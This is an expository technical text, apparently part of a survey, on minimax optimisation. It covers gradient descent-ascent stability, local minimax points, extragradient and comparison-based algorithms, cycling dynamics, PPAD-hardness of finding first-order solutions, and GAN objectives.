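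The point remains unstable even if the max-player sees the new x before updating y. The x-update multiplies areas in the plane by 1 + 2η and the y-update leaves them unchanged, but areas would have to shrink near a stable point. Zhang and colleagues prove this instability for the almost identical game −x² + xy, and show that adding momentum fails there as well.

Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-Timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, work out the eigenvalues in the general case. When B is singular, J/γ can have a third kind of eigenvalue besides the fast and slow ones. These come in pairs near ±iσ/√γ, where σ measures how strongly x is coupled to the flat directions of y. The pairs are purely imaginary to leading order, so smaller terms determine the sign of their real part. In −x² + 2xy the pair is 1/γ ± i√(4/γ − 1/γ²), and its positive real part makes the origin unstable.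 In x² + xy the real part is −1/γ, and the origin is stable at every ratio. They prove that if a pair has a positive real part, or is too close to the imaginary axis for the step size, then at any large enough ratio GDA converges to the point only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

### Whether such points matter

The case for ignoring these points is that almost all smooth zero-sum games have no local solution of this kind, as Fiez and Ratliff note. In the example, adding −(μ/2)y² to −x² + 2xy for a small μ > 0 gives B = −μ and makes the origin a strict local minimax point. Adding +(μ/2)y² instead makes y = 0 a minimum for the max-player, so the origin is no longer a solution.

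This argument is weaker than it looks, because a nearly singular B causes nearly the same problem. With −(μ/2)y² added, GDA needs γ > 2/μ. For μ = 0.001, the ratio γ must exceed 2,000, so the min-player's steps become very small relative to the max-player's.

Chae and colleagues argue that singular B arises in practice, citing over-parameterised training, where a model has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Payoffs that are linear in y are another common source. For example, minimising g(x) subject to c(x) = 0 can be written as the game g(x) + y·c(x), where y is a multiplier and B = 0 everywhere. The fair-classification game with weighted losses is also linear in the max-player's weights.

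These two sources affect GDA differently. Suppose that rescaling a discriminator's weights leaves its output unchanged, and let v be the direction of the rescaling. The payoff is constant along v whatever the min-player does, so at a stationary point both Bv = 0 and Cv = 0. The corresponding eigenvalue of J is 0, and near the point GDA neither shrinks nor amplifies a displacement along v. In a bilinear game Bv = 0 but Cv ≠ 0, and this coupling causes the rotation.

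An example from Chae and colleagues has both kinds of flat direction:

f = ½x₁² − ½(y₁ − y₃)² + x₂y₂.

Its local minimax points form the line where x₁ = x₂ = y₂ = 0 and y₁ = y₃. Neither player's payoff changes along this line. GDA moves away from all of these points, but only because of the term x₂y₂. Over-parameterisation therefore makes GDA move away from local minimax points only if the max-player's flat directions are also coupled to x.

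### Second-order tests when B is singular

When B is singular, the basic test requires only B ⪯ 0, which is very weak. Zhang and colleagues strengthen it by studying g_ε, the worst-case function with the max-player confined to a ball of radius ε around y\*. If the min-player moves from x\* in a direction t, the initial slope of g_ε is the largest value of ∂f/∂x(x\*, y)·t over all best responses y to x\* within the ball.

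If this slope is positive for every small ε, the min-player loses to first order, and curvature in that direction is irrelevant. If the slope is zero for small ε, the direction is called critical, and a local minimax point must satisfy

tᵀAt + ½ limsup [ max(∂f/∂x(x\*, z)·t, 0)² / (f(x\*, y\*) − f(x\*, z)) ] ≥ 0,

where z approaches y\* and the fraction counts as 0 if its denominator is 0. The fraction weighs what the max-player gains by moving to z once x has moved against what the move costs at x\*. When B ≺ 0, every direction is critical and the formula reduces to tᵀSt ≥ 0.

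The game −x² + xy³ has no critical directions at the origin. At x = 0 every y gives payoff 0, so every y in the ball is a best answer, and the slope of g_ε is ε³ in both directions. The origin therefore passes the test even though A = −2. In the game xy³ − y⁶, all second derivatives vanish at the origin, and y = 0 is the only best answer to x = 0. Both directions are critical, and the formula gives ½ · z⁶/z⁶ = ½ > 0. Direct calculation confirms this, since the best answer satisfies y³ = x/2 and gives payoff x²/4.

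One has to check each direction t separately. The origin of −x² − y⁴ + 4xy² is not a local minimax point, although Zhang and colleagues present it as one. They compute 6 for t = 1, but the same formula gives −2 for t = −1. If x is negative, the max-player's best response is y = 0, and the payoff is −x², which is below the payoff of 0 at the origin.

A sufficient condition needs more than a strict inequality along critical directions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with

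f = (2x₁ + x₁² + x₂²)y + x₁³.

If the min-player moves a short distance from the origin in a straight line, the max-player's best response raises the payoff. But the min-player can lower the payoff by following the circle 2x₁ + x₁² + x₂² = 0, which passes through the origin. On this circle y has no effect, and the payoff is x₁³, which is negative except at the origin.

These examples led to a correction in Jin and colleagues' paper. Zhang and colleagues observed that Proposition 19 in an earlier version, a second-order necessary condition, was correct for quadratic functions but did not distinguish critical directions from others or account for higher-order terms. Jin and colleagues thank Zhang and Yu for raising a technical issue with the proposition. Their August 2020 version requires S ⪰ 0 only when B ≺ 0.

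Chae and colleagues prove that the curvature conditions for quadratic games remain necessary at calm points, where the max-player can answer any move of length δ within a distance Mδ for some constant M. These conditions are B ⪯ 0, and uᵀ(A − CB†Cᵀ)u ≥ 0 whenever Cᵀu lies in the range of B.

Calmness matters because it makes both players' moves of order δ, so all terms beyond the quadratic ones shrink faster than δ². In −x² + xy³, the max-player's answer to a move of size δ has to be of order δ^(1/3), which makes xy³ of order δ², the same as the quadratic term. At the origin of −x² + 2xy, the second part of the condition holds vacuously, because B = 0 and so 2u lies in the range of B only for u = 0.

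### The extragradient method

G. M. Korpelevich proposed the extragradient method in 1976. One update has four steps:

1. Compute both gradients at the current point (x, y).
2. Take a trial GDA step to a point (x′, y′).
3. Compute both gradients again at (x′, y′).
4. Return to (x, y) and make the actual step with the gradients from step 3.

For f = xy with both step sizes equal to 0.1 and starting point (1, 0), the trial step leads to (1, 0.1), which is where one GDA update would end, at distance 1.005 from the origin. The min-player's gradient at the trial point is 0.1, so the actual step leads to (0.99, 0.1), at distance 0.995. Under GDA, the min-player would not start to reduce x until the second update.

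If λ is an eigenvalue of J and r = ηλ, GDA multiplies a displacement along the eigenvector by 1 + r, and the extragradient method multiplies it by 1 + r + r². For a pure rotation, r = iω for some real ω ≠ 0. GDA then always increases the squared length of the displacement. The extragradient method multiplies it by 1 − ω² + ω⁴, which is below 1 if |ω| < 1.

In −x² + 2xy this inward pull must also outweigh the min-player's outward push. Let s = γη be the max-player's step. When η and ηs are small, the extragradient method multiplies the distance from the origin by about

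1 + η(1 − 2s)

per update on average. The term η comes from the min-player's negative curvature, and −2ηs from the rotation. The origin is therefore stable only if s is above roughly 1/2, however small η is. With η = 0.01, the distance grows by about 0.2% per update at s = 0.4 and shrinks by about 0.9% at s = 1. GDA moves away by 3% per update at s = 1.

This explains why the two players need different step sizes and why the max-player's must not be too small. The inward pull is proportional to the product of the two step sizes, while the outward push is proportional only to η, so shrinking η does not change which is larger. If both step sizes go to zero, the extragradient method behaves like GDA and no longer converges to the point. Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that the usual analysis, which replaces an algorithm with its continuous-time limit, can be misleading here. They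 find that optimistic GDA also needs a large max-player step.

Making the trial step longer than the actual step also makes the method more stable. For −x² + 2xy, this lowers the required trial step s from about 1/2 towards 1/4, but never below 1/4.

Chae and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the matrix (A C; −Cᵀ −B) never stretches a vector by more than a factor L, that the Hessian is nonsingular at the point, and that either B or the restricted form of the Schur complement in the condition above is nonsingular. They also define a number s₀ that compares the outward push with the rotation. For −(a/2)x² + cxy with a > 0, it equals a/(2c²). The point satisfies their second-order condition and s₀ < 1/(2L) if and only if there is a threshold below 1/L such that, for every max-player step between the threshold and 1/L, the method is stable at the point once γ is large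 enough. They also prove that, when γ is large enough and the steps are below about 0.62/L, the method almost surely avoids any given stationary point that strictly violates the second-order condition.

The requirement on s₀ is a real restriction. In −x² + 2xy, s₀ = 1/4 and L ≈ 3.24, so 1/(2L) ≈ 0.15 and the theorem does not apply, although a step of s = 1 works. A small change to the game makes the method fail altogether. Add a coordinate y₂ with its own term:

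f = −x² + 2xy₁ − (5/2)y₂².

The origin is still a calm local minimax point with a nonsingular Hessian. But y₂ converges only if s < 1/5, and x and y₁ converge only if s > 1/4, so no single max-player step makes all three coordinates converge to the origin.

### A second-order test cannot see the fourth power

Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) posed as an open problem whether any first-order method converges only to local minimax points (*Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?*). A first-order method can use only values and gradients of f. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent with random starts almost surely avoids strict saddle points, but minimax optimisation has no comparable result. The extragradient method does not settle the question, partly because of the restriction on s₀ and partly because points that satisfy the second-order condition need not be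 local minimax points.

The game

f = −x² + 2xy + y⁴

shows the second problem. At the origin its Hessian is (−2 2; 2 0), which has determinant −4 and is nonsingular. The second-order condition holds, as it does for −x² + 2xy. But f(0, y) = y⁴, so y = 0 is the max-player's worst answer to x = 0, and the origin is not a local minimax point. If we change the sign of y⁴, it becomes a local minimax point again.

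The sign of the y⁴ term has no effect on the second derivatives at the origin. If a method's update is a smooth combination of gradients at points that converge to the stationary point as the iterate does, its linear approximation there depends only on those second derivatives. Such a method is linearly stable at the origin in all three games or in none. The extragradient method at s = 1 is therefore also stable at the wrong point, and better tuning cannot change this. To distinguish these games, an algorithm has to use information about the payoff some distance away from the iterate.

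Chae and colleagues also question whether local minimax points are the right target. They consider −(a/2)x² + cxy with a > 0 and y confined to [−1, 1]. The origin is a local minimax point, but the min-player can make the payoff negative by moving far enough, whatever the max-player does. They suggest an alternative definition that excludes the origin by letting the max-player respond only in directions in the range of B. Their objection to local minimax points seems weak, because the worst-case function −(a/2)x² + |cx| has an ordinary local minimum at 0, and a local minimum need not be global. If y is unrestricted, the origin is also a global minimax point.

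### An algorithm that compares payoffs

In *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (November 2026), Haichen Hu and David Simchi-Levi answer the question for calm local minimax points with a nonsingular Hessian. The origin is such a point for xy, where the max-player need not respond at all, and for −x² + 2xy, where M = 1/2 is enough, but not for −x² + xy³.

The algorithm pulls y towards a slowly moving copy v with strength p = Lq, where q, between 0 and 1, is the scale of the current trial and L now bounds the size of the Hessian of f everywhere. One update proceeds as follows:

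1. **Gradient step.** With η₀ = 1/(4L), x moves by −η₀q² ∂f/∂x, y moves by η₀(∂f/∂y − p(y − v)), and v moves by η₀q²p(y − v).
2. **Trial move.** The algorithm draws a random point ŷ within distance q of the new y.
3. **Comparison.** With the new x held fixed, it replaces y by ŷ if this raises the payoff by more than a margin.
4. **Check on movement.** If the whole update is longer than a shrinking allowance, the algorithm discards it and starts a new trial.

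The pull gives the max-player the curvature that the payoff lacks. For −x² + 2xy, y quickly settles where 2x = p(y − v), so y = v + 2x/p. Up to the common factor η₀q², x then changes at the rate (2 − 4/p)x − 2v and v at the rate 2x. The matrix of this slow system has determinant 4 and trace 2 − 4/p, so the origin is stable for p < 2 once the ratio is large enough, and neither step has to be large. At any fixed point v = y, so the pull is zero there and the fixed points are exactly the stationary points of f.

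The gradient step alone would also settle at the origin of −x² + 2xy + y⁴, so the algorithm needs the comparison to reject that point. The margin is

q·√( Lq(‖∇f‖ + p‖y − v‖) ),

which goes to zero as the iterates settle. Near the wrong point, a random move of length d raises the payoff by about d⁴, a fixed amount that eventually exceeds the margin.

Near a correct point, the margin has to block moves with tiny gains. For the objective xy, at distance d from the origin, a trial move of length up to q gains at most about qd, while the margin is at least q√(qd). The margin is therefore larger whenever d < q. The square root makes the margin shrink more slowly than the possible gain as d falls.

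The trial move must be short enough to stay within the neighbourhood where y\* is a local maximum. The size of that neighbourhood is not known in advance, so the algorithm uses restarts to find a scale that works. Each trial begins by fixing a number α, which is at most 1/2 and depends on the size of the gradient at the starting point. The nth update, counting from n = 0, may move the variables by at most α²(1 − α)ⁿ, so the total movement in a trial never exceeds α and a trial that never fails must converge. After a failure the algorithm halves q. Once a preset number of trials have failed, it draws q at random and draws its starting points from a normal distribution centred on the original one.

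### What the algorithm guarantees

Hu and Simchi-Levi prove a local and a global theorem. Both assume that f has continuous second derivatives, bounded by L over the whole space.

If the Hessian is nonsingular at a calm local minimax point, the algorithm converges to that point from every start close enough to it, whatever the random draws. It does so after a bounded number of restarts, and the distance to the point shrinks geometrically in the last trial. The result allows other stationary points to be degenerate.

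If the Hessian is nonsingular at every stationary point and a calm local minimax point exists, the algorithm almost surely converges to a calm local minimax point from any non-stationary starting point.

The local theorem covers −x² + 2xy₁ − (5/2)y₂², where the extragradient method fails to converge to the local minimax point. The global theorem is the first to give convergence to local minimax points, including non-strict ones, rather than to points that pass a second-order test. But the assumptions exclude many games. They require bounded second derivatives, which excludes any payoff with a fourth power, such as −x² + 2xy + y⁴, unless the payoff is modified far from the origin. They also require a nonsingular Hessian, which excludes sin(x + y), whose stationary points form lines.

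Requiring the Hessian of f to be invertible also excludes the over-parameterised models that Chae and colleagues give as a reason to study singular B. If rescaling the max-player's weights leaves f unchanged, the direction v of the rescaling satisfies Bv = 0 and Cv = 0, so the Hessian sends (0, v) to zero and is singular. The theorems therefore cover flat directions that come from bilinear coupling but not those that come from redundant parameters.

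Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the comparison step in small experiments. One payoff is x²/2 + xy plus a term with bounded curvature that behaves like 50y⁴ near zero. The origin is a stationary point but not a local minimax point, and the two local minimax points are at about (0.277, −0.277) and (−0.277, 0.277). They started 30 runs very close to the origin. Their method moved away and approached a local minimax point, while two extragradient methods went to the origin. Without the comparison, their method also went to the origin.

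On the function xy with the margin set to zero, the method accepted about half of its random moves and never converged. With the margin, it accepted none and converged. These runs used fixed parameters and no restarts, so they support the comparison and the use of the margin but do not test the full algorithm.

Another test had two coordinates per player and included the terms −x₁²/2 + x₁y₁. The extragradient method of Chae and colleagues oscillated in these coordinates, as the stability calculation predicts, because the terms need a max-player step above about 1 for stability and the run used 1/36. The test gives little evidence about the method with larger steps, although steps near 1 would be far above the 1/L = 1/9 that its theorem allows in that game.

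The global theorem gives no bound on the running time, and its proof relies on random restarts landing near a solution. With ten coordinates per player, x, y and v have 30 in total, and the chance that one draw from the normal distribution lands within 0.1 of a given point is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Almost-sure convergence may therefore take far too long in high dimensions, unless the early trials near the start succeed.

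Hu and Simchi-Levi say their result partially resolves the open problem. No first-order method is yet known to converge only to local minimax points when these may be degenerate or not calm. Hu and Simchi-Levi also leave open how many gradients and comparisons their algorithm needs, and how to choose the margin when gradients and payoffs are noisy, as they are in most machine learning.

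## When gradient descent-ascent never settles, and how hard local solutions are to find

GDA can stop at stable fixed points, but some runs never stop. Unlike gradient descent, GDA has no quantity that always decreases, so it can cycle. The lack of such a quantity also helps explain why local solutions of games are hard to compute, even for algorithms very different from GDA.

### Cycles that attract

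Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, study a game that differs from xy only by a small term. With 0.1 as the size of that term, it is

f(x, y) = xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4).

The x-derivative is y and the y-derivative is x + 0.1(y − y³), so the origin is the only stationary point. Take γ = 1 and very small steps, and let r be the distance from the origin. Then ½r² changes at the rate

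−xy + xy + 0.1(y² − y⁴) = 0.1(y² − y⁴).

The small term pushes the players outwards while |y| < 1 and inwards while |y| > 1. Since it is small, each lap around the origin is nearly a circle. Over a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the two pushes balance at r² = 4/3. Runs spiral towards this circle whether they start inside or outside it. A run that starts at distance 0.1 from the origin takes about 11 laps to get close to the circle.

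The cycle near r = 1.15 is an attracting set, meaning that GDA approaches it from every nearby starting point. It contains no stationary point, so the fixed-point analysis in earlier sections cannot detect it.

Apart from the units and the sign of x, this is the quartic game −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy. It has two global minimax points but no local ones, so GDA has no local minimax point to find. The cycle is still a poor outcome for the min-player. The min-player's best choice is x = 0, where the worst-case payoff φ is 0.025. On the cycle, x swings between about −1.15 and 1.15, and φ is about 2.2 at both ends.

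Raising γ does not remove the cycle, because for any γ the two rates of change combine into van der Pol's equation, a standard model of an oscillator, which has an attracting cycle at every positive value of its parameter (here 0.1√γ). But a large γ makes the cycle less harmful. The max-player stays near one peak until x has moved far enough for that peak to vanish, then jumps to the other. In the limit of large γ, x stays within about 0.04 of zero and φ never exceeds about 0.07.

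### Other algorithms follow the same cycle

The extragradient method converges on xy, so one might expect it to escape. Hsieh and colleagues prove that it does not when the step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. They write GDA, the extragradient method, optimistic GDA and several others in a common form:

z_new = z + step × (GDA direction + error).

For the extragradient method, the error is the difference between the gradients at the trial point and at the current point, and it is proportional to the step size. As the steps shrink, the error does too, and all these algorithms end up following the same continuous-time path. In xy, only the error pushes the players inwards or outwards, so it decides the outcome even when it is tiny. The 0.1 term has a fixed strength, so it outweighs the error once the steps are small enough.

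By their theorem, a run that starts near an attracting set converges to that set with probability as close to 1 as desired if the steps are small enough, even with noisy gradients. The result also holds with alternating updates, several max-player steps per min-player step, or averaging each new point with the previous one.

With a constant step η, the extragradient method pulls the iterates inward, which shrinks the cycle to r² ≈ (4/3)(1 − 10η). Above about η = 0.1, the method converges to the origin. Converging there is no improvement for a min-player who moves first, because f(0, y) has a local minimum at y = 0, which makes it the max-player's worst nearby choice.

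A cycle can also surround a stable point and keep runs away from it. Hsieh and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + g(x) − g(y), where g(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

GDA is stable at a point near (0.08, 0.41), but an unstable cycle surrounds it, and runs that start beyond this cycle drift to a second, attracting cycle further out. At the point, A ≈ 0.46, B ≈ 0.37 and C = 1, so the max-player is at a local minimum and the point is a strict local maximin point, which is a solution for a game in which the max-player leads. GDA is stable there only for γ below about 1.24. The point has been called a desirable solution that existing algorithms are unlikely to find. The unstable cycle does make it hard to reach, but the second derivatives do not support calling it desirable.

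### Cycles under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The payoffs in these examples have several peaks or valleys in one player's variable. A natural guess is that GDA converges if each player, taken alone, has an easy problem. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which Ha's games satisfy in y, is a standard way to make "easy" precise. The two-sided version asks it of both players, with some constant K:

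f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y) ≤ K‖∂f/∂x‖²

φ(x) − f(x, y) ≤ K‖∂f/∂y‖².

If a player's gradient is zero, that player has a global best response, so every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium. Gradient descent on a single PL function converges to a minimum at a geometric rate.

Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructs a smooth payoff on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided PL condition and has a single stationary point, at the origin. Yet continuous-time GDA with γ = 1 circles the origin forever when started from any point in some open set.

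The construction begins with the payoff

(k/2)x² + xy − (k/2)y², where k ≈ 0.253,

near the origin. The origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium, so runs that start close to it converge. Further out, Mourrat designs the level curves of f instead of writing down a formula:

1. The x-derivative vanishes only on the line y = −kx, and the y-derivative only on the line x = ky. Each player then has exactly one best response to any move of the other, and the curvature there has the right sign. On a bounded square this is enough for the two-sided PL condition.
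2. Away from these lines, the condition bounds each gradient from below but leaves their ratio free. That ratio determines the direction in which GDA moves.
3. Mourrat chooses the ratio so that, far enough from the origin, GDA never changes the quantity

 E = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴.

E is constant on closed loops shaped like rounded squares, and GDA follows these loops. The x-derivative is zero on the line y = −kx, so GDA moves only vertically there, and the loops must be vertical where they cross it. This requires k³ + k² + k = 1/3, which gives k ≈ 0.253.

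A short extra step makes the payoff strongly convex in x. Replace f by F = e^(βf)/β for a large number β. The gradients of F are those of f multiplied by the positive number e^(βf), so GDA follows the same paths at a different speed. The second derivative in x becomes

(∂²f/∂x² + β(∂f/∂x)²)·e^(βf).

The first term is positive where ∂f/∂x is zero or small, and a large β makes the second term dominate everywhere else. So strong convexity for one player and PL for the other do not guarantee convergence either. Strong convexity in x and strong concavity in y would guarantee it, because the distance to the equilibrium then always shrinks.

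The result rules out a general convergence guarantee for equal speeds. It does not contradict the theorems that guarantee global convergence when the ratio γ is large enough for the payoff's constants, and Ha's cycles had already shown that the required ratio can be large. Mourrat's proof covers only continuous time. The loops form a continuous family, and none of them attracts nearby trajectories, so discrete steps could push a run off its loop. Mourrat expects the result to hold for discrete steps too but has not proved it.

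### Gradient descent with a maximisation oracle

Cycles arise because the min-player reacts to a max-player who has not finished responding. Jin and colleagues analyse a method that removes the delay. At each step an oracle, a subroutine whose workings the analysis ignores, returns an answer ŷ whose payoff is within ε of the best possible, f(x, ŷ) ≥ φ(x) − ε. The min-player then takes one step

x_new = x − η ∂f/∂x(x, ŷ).

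This is approximately gradient descent on φ, so the method has a quantity to reduce. The kinks in φ are an obstacle. The slope of |x|, the worst-case function of matching pennies, is 1 or −1 arbitrarily close to the minimum, so a small slope cannot serve as the test of success. Jin and colleagues therefore measure the slope of a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope

φ_λ(x) = min over x′ of [ φ(x′) + ‖x − x′‖²/(2λ) ].

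For φ(x) = |x| and λ = 1/2, φ_λ(x) equals x² when |x| ≤ 1/2 and |x| − 1/4 otherwise, so its slope falls to zero at the minimum. In general, if φ_λ has slope e at x, then some point within λe of x is nearly stationary for φ.

Let ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of f and G that of f, and set λ = 1/(2ℓ). After T steps of size s/√(T+1), the squared slope of φ_λ at a randomly chosen iterate is on average at most

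2(φ_λ(x₀) − min φ + ℓG²s²) / (s√(T+1)) + 4ℓε.

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, so halving the slope takes about 16 times as many steps. The second term comes from the oracle's error and does not shrink.

In the game xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4), the method moves x towards 0 and then keeps it within about one step of 0, while the oracle's answer flips between y ≈ 1 and y ≈ −1. The method finds the x that minimises φ even though the game has no local minimax point, but it does not find a pair at which both players could stay. In other games, the x it returns may be stationary for φ without minimising it.

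The guarantee requires an oracle that finds a nearly global best answer at every x, which is NP-hard in general. The theorem describes training reasonably well where plain gradient ascent is a good substitute for the oracle, as Mądry and colleagues' experiment suggests it is for image alterations. For a discriminator with many weights, most of the difficulty is in finding that answer, which the theorem assumes the oracle can do.

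### A solution that always exists

One reason to look for local solutions is to avoid the NP-hardness of finding global ones, and in ordinary minimisation this works. With step size 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes, gradient descent lowers the function f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L) per step. If f stays between −M and M, the gradient norm must therefore fall below any target g > 0 within 4ML/g² steps.

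To ask the same question about games, complexity theorists use a target that every game has. Let X and Y be compact and convex. An ε-approximate first-order solution is a point (x\*, y\*) with

∂f/∂x · (x − x\*) ≥ −ε for every x in X and ∂f/∂y · (y − y\*) ≤ ε for every y in Y.

To first order, neither player can gain more than ε by moving alone. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that such a point exists using Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. They apply it to one step of GDA followed by projection, which moves each player to the nearest permitted point. At a fixed point, x\* is the projection of x\* − ∂f/∂x, so no permitted direction makes an acute angle with −∂f/∂x, which is the first inequality with ε = 0. The max-player's inequality follows in the same way.

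First-order solutions are guaranteed to exist, but the test for them ignores curvature. For (x − y)² on [0, 1]², the exact first-order solutions are all the points with x = y, where the max-player is at its worst choice. On such a domain, every local Nash equilibrium and every local minimax point is a first-order solution, but a first-order solution is often neither.

On the whole space, with a bounded payoff f, an approximately stationary point is easy to find by running gradient descent on f in x and y together, as if both players wanted to minimize it. This leads to a point where both gradients are small, which is all that stationarity requires, even though the max-player wants to increase f. For f = sin(x + y), it leads to x + y = −π/2, the worst outcome for the max-player. On a box, the method can fail because descent may stop at a boundary where the gradient is not small. For f = y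 on [0, 1]², it ends at y = 0, where the max-player gains by moving to y = 1.

### PPAD in plain words

A network with 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one incoming and one outgoing link, consists of separate lines and loops. Given a small program that computes the neighbours of any node, and one node that is the end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist because every line has two ends, but walking along the line could take exponentially many steps, and no known method is always fast.

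PPAD is the class of problems that can be efficiently translated into the End-of-the-Line problem. Its hardest problems include finding approximate Brouwer fixed points and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player has their own payoff table. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, but NP-hardness doesn't naturally apply to problems that always have a solution.

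### Hardness when constraints link the players

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding an ε-approximate first-order solution is PPAD-complete when a joint constraint links x and y. This holds even if 1/ε and the smoothness constants grow only polynomially with the number of variables d. They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an algorithm using only values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, d and the smoothness constants.

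They explain the difference from minimisation using paths along which one player at a time improves its payoff. If both players minimise the same payoff, it falls at every step, so its value can be used to measure progress along the path. In a zero-sum game, the same few values can recur throughout a long path, and the path can form a loop.

A payoff used in reductions of this kind makes the mechanism concrete. Let M be any continuous map from a box to itself, let

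f(x, y) = (x − M(x)) · (x − y),

and require x and y to stay very close together. The y-gradient is M(x) − x, so the max-player moves towards M(x). Since x − y is tiny, the x-gradient is almost x − M(x), so the min-player also moves towards M(x). The pair travels as one particle along an arbitrary field of directions, which gradient descent on a single function cannot do. It can stop only near a fixed point of M, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

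This argument needs the joint constraint, because the payoff is linear in y and first-order methods can solve such games when the constraint is absent. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if the two players face different constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear payoffs. Neither adversarial training nor a GAN constrains the players' choices jointly, so for several years these results had little bearing on the games that motivated the subject.

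### Hardness with independent constraints

Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap in February 2026. They prove that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each variable ranges freely over [0, 1], again with 1/ε polynomial in d. This case was harder because nothing keeps x near y, and if one player tries to imitate the other, the other gains by moving away. They design the payoff so that this move away carries information the proof can use.

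1. It encodes a circuit of logic gates. Each node has its own variables for both players, and the node has the value 1 if the two players' variables are far apart and 0 if they are close.
2. When a gate's output should be 1, the payoff switches on a term like the one above, with a linear field. The two players can then rest close together only at a solution of another PPAD-hard problem. Otherwise they end up far apart, which correctly records a 1.
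3. A node that feeds other gates also feels an unwanted force of unknown strength. The construction therefore makes n copies of each node's variables and adds a different compensating force to each. The unwanted force grows only like log n while the compensating forces cover a range proportional to n, so in some copies the two nearly cancel.

Any approximate first-order solution thus solves either the circuit or the hidden problem, and both are PPAD-hard. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, also from 2026, proves exponential lower bounds on the number of queries when the domain is a box.

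Those payoffs are complicated, but Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (June 2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is already PPAD-hard for quadratic payoffs on a box, even when no variable appears squared and each appears in at most three terms. On the whole space, the stationary points of a quadratic game solve a system of linear equations, but on a box each coordinate can also rest at 0 or 1 with a nonzero derivative, which gives three cases per coordinate. With 20 coordinates there are about 3.5 billion combinations, each with its own linear system.

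The proof first handles cubic payoffs, then replaces each cubic term with a quadratic one that uses extra variables to approximate its derivative. The replacement can't be exact in general, because some cubic games have only irrational solutions, while a quadratic game always has a rational solution.

These constructions need many variables. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the problem is CLS-hard even with one variable per player on [0, 1]². CLS is the part of PPAD in which a score also rises along every line, so finding the end of a line is also a local search. CLS-hardness is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness. The result concerns very high accuracy, where it makes an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in log(1/ε), the number of correct digits, very unlikely.

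They also prove that every deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so two more digits of accuracy multiply this minimum by 10. Searching a fine grid over the square solves the problem with on the order of 1/ε² queries, so moderate accuracy in two dimensions still takes little computation.

None of these theorems directly establishes how hard it is to find a local minimax point when one exists, because the hard games may have none. They do show that no algorithm can quickly find even the much weaker first-order solution in every game on a box, unless PPAD problems can be solved quickly. They don't rule out algorithms that converge with no bound on their running time, such as the one in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, which works on the whole space.

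### Games that first-order methods solve

Hardness for general payoffs does not rule out efficient algorithms for payoffs with more structure. The table covers problems where the two players' constraints are independent or absent and the gradients are Lipschitz.

| Payoff | What first-order methods find | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly convex in x, strongly concave in y | The Nash equilibrium | The error shrinks by a constant factor per update |
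| Convex in x, concave in y | An approximate Nash equilibrium | Polynomial in 1/ε |
| Nonconvex in x, concave in y | An approximate first-order solution | Polynomial in 1/ε and d |
| Nonconvex in x, PL in y | A near-stationary point of φ | Polynomial, with γ of order κ² for plain GDA |

Bernasconi and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that local solutions for a quadratic payoff can be hard to find only if the payoff is both nonconvex in x and nonconcave in y. An and Lu's 2025 rates for convex-concave quadratics fall under the first two rows, and Ha's 2026 lower bound on the ratio belongs to the last.

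In the last two rows, gradient ascent reliably finds a nearly best answer to any x, so it can serve as the maximisation oracle. Progress can then be measured by the decrease in φ, whereas general games have no such decreasing quantity. Nonconvexity in x does little harm, since it only makes the min-player's task ordinary nonconvex minimisation. The structure of the max-player's problem matters most. Unfortunately, when the max-player is a neural network, its payoff is rarely concave in the network's weights.

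## What trained generative adversarial networks show

The theorems so far give little information about where training ends when both players are neural networks. Researchers have compared the local notions with trained networks mainly for GANs. Most of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2022 and comes from experiments with networks and images that are small by current standards.

### The objective

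The payoff in the original GAN is

V(G, D) = E[log D(X)] + E[log(1 − D(G(Z)))],

where X is a real sample, Z is random noise and G(Z) is a generated sample. D(s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that s is real. As before, the generator's weights are x and the discriminator's are y.

Suppose the discriminator can be any function. At a point where real samples have density p and generated samples have density q, it maximises p log D + q log(1 − D), and the maximum is at D = p/(p + q). The worst-case function φ is then, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

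Wasserstein GANs use the payoff E[D(X)] − E[D(G(Z))], where D has slope at most 1. The maximum over D is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the generator's distribution into the data distribution. A second-order version uses half the squared distance instead. Many experiments also use the "non-saturating" generator loss mentioned earlier, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

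### When the generator cannot match the data

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) begins with the known result that if some generator G\* reproduces the data distribution exactly, then G\* and a constant discriminator form a Nash equilibrium. The discriminator cannot do better than a constant when the generated and real distributions are equal, and every generator gets the same payoff against a constant discriminator.

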